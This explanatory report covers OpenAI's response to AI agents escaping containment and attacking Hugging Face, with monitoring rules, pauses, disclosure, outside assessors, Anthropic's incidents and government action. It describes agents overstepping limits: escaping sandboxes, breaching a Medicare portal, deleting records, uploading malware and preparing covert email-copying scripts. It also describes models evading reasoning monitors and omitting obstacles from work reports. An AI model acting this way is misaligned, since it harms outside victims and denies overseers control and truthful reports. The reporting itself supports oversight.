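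OpenAI also more strictly separated its research systems from one another and from the internet. Even so, on 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the model contacted an outside chatbot.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments to find the remaining weak points. In a statement carried by ANI, the company said the agents had escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It said it had repaired these flaws and had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. The exercise showed that the repairs of July and August had been incomplete, but it is also a reason to think those made during the September pause were better.

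One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew that the fault was a security risk, but no new version had come out. Users of the published version were exposed for months.

On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The claim is plausible given how much work OpenAI had done by then, but its word alone is weak evidence because it had also considered its system repaired on 7 July.

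The repairs seem to have fixed the faults they targeted, but each time agents found a different one. They could search for faults faster than OpenAI's staff could.

### Monitoring and the power to stop

The most useful change was in monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI already monitored many training runs, but not the tests in which the July attack began. Its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), required monitoring of all training and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, the rule covered every use of the model with tools.

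The August announcement also gave the staff on duty less discretion. On 27 June the staff on call had looked into an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, if monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff receive an urgent alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

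OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen a measure that used less. The extra computing also gives OpenAI a reason to cut back on monitoring once memories of the incident fade.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. The later incidents are more convincing evidence. The Insider reports that OpenAI said a monitor caught the September escape, and OpenAI says automated monitoring also caught the October event.

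TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. The company has since built Control Room, which can halt any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models until it is working again. Researchers must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, before they run a model as an agent.

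The event of 17 October tested these arrangements 16 days after training had resumed. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that was asked during a training run to write a document about health and fitness priorities. When its working history grew too long, software replaced it with a summary, as is routine in such systems. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, and then prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and no email went out.

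OpenAI thinks the behaviour "might be rooted in" training that teaches models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads. If so, an attempt to correct one kind of misbehaviour produced another. In August, OpenAI had announced related training to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, but it has not established that this training was responsible.

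The monitoring rules lasted into the autumn, but monitoring may be getting less effective. In its safety report for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, and that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. He accepts that monitors reading both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts for now. A monitor did catch the October event, which supports him on that point, but the agent does not seem to have been trying to avoid monitoring.

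### Telling outsiders

In June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

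OpenAI changed its rules on disclosure after outsiders exposed another case. In early September, researchers reported that agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI published six incidents under that framework on 17 September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

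In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but had not found or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By 23 October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI was disclosing incidents faster by then. It took almost three months to tell Australia about the June breach and about one month to make the October event public, though the October event was easier to report because it had harmed nobody outside the company.

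Of the changes developers made, disclosure seems the least likely to disappear unnoticed. It continued after training resumed, and researchers, journalists and affected organisations are now looking for cases themselves.

### The outside assessors

On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

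Apollo's part bears most directly on scheming. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. The results could show whether test scores were the July agents' only concern.

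thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors do not have employee-level access. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its researchers use, according to what each assessment needs. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Inc. Russia (2026) adds that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance. These limits matter if the problem lies somewhere that nobody thought to include. Still, METR's August investigation improved because OpenAI widened its access twice after the investigators had asked questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

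### How much OpenAI slowed down

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*. Altman said at the time, "I think it is a good time to slow down." But OpenAI has pointed out that the pause "did not halt all research". Some work resumed under new controls while the company was still moving other work to safer systems.

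It is hard to say how much of this slowdown the Hugging Face attack caused. In its announcement, OpenAI also cited evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety rules, which might have slowed the company even without an incident. OpenAI also says the delays were costly, but outsiders cannot know how much progress it would have made without them.

The second pause began 23 days after the largest run had restarted. News reports first linked it to OpenAI's disclosure, on 25 September, that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the announcement a few hours after that disclosure. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's incident report instead links the pause to the escape of 20 September. OpenAI later said it resumed on 1 October,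 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

OpenAI's second pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, but it was shorter than the August one. The company said in September that it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". It fixed the problems its test teams had found, cut off internet access and restarted within a week of that statement. The public learned of the restart three weeks later. Together, the two pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, and 1 October.

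Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a product because of how the model behaved. GPT-6.2 Astra followed soon after. It is OpenAI's first public model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety rules. OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

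Neither prediction fits this record well. OpenAI mostly carried on when its staff saw the first signs, but after another company made an attack public, it stopped for days or weeks before continuing with more capable models. Its changes in practice outlasted the pause and made it easier to resume, because OpenAI could argue that new monitors and closed environments had brought the danger that justified the pause under control.

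OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge. Regular pauses would be an improvement on June, when nobody stopped the test. They would still be very different from a halt until the underlying problem is solved, because OpenAI has ended each pause so far when it judged its own safeguards good enough.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, a model taking a cybersecurity test had internet access by mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into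 unrelated accounts before backing off.

Unlike in the July attack, the agents in these cases did not have to escape, because Anthropic had left the connection open. Checking the test environment carefully could prevent a repeat without any change to the models. But that would not explain why some models backed off or tried to stop while others deleted records, and a later mistake of the same kind could cause the same harm.

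Anthropic made the first pledge on outside scrutiny, and OpenAI then adopted part of it. But the behaviour of Anthropic's models was no more reassuring than that of OpenAI's. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 occasions in August on which models used social engineering, or manipulation of people, to achieve their goals. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These counts can't be used to rank the two companies without knowing how many times the institute ran each model.

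The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The centre counts reported incidents, so some of the rise may reflect the attention that followed Hugging Face's disclosure.

### What governments did

No government in these accounts ordered a developer to stop training. In September, President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, but soon afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that "they", whom he did not name, wanted to stop American progress because the United States was leading China, and that he meant to keep the lead. Trump was applying the second prediction's argument about rival companies to countries.

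OpenAI committed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. ITPro treats the accord as political pressure that forced the company to admit assessors, while thezvi thinks nobody forced it. OpenAI said only that the assessments "support our commitments". The accord probably helped turn a pledge into signed contracts, but it may also have let the company settle for less than Altman had promised.

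Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. In a September declaration, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for compulsory testing before release and for laws to keep systems that fail safety and control tests off the market.

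On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition law, alleging at least 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Prosecutors also say the company misled consumers about how reliable its technology is. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, citing its technical report, its new means of stopping dangerous tasks and its round-the-clock response team. It also argues that the suit singles it out for risks that all large developers face.

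The figure of 80 is an allegation that no court has examined yet. Prosecutors are asking for orders that would require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. So far the company has decided for itself when to pause, what to repair and when to resume. It could relax its new rules in the same way, but it could not relax a court order on its own.
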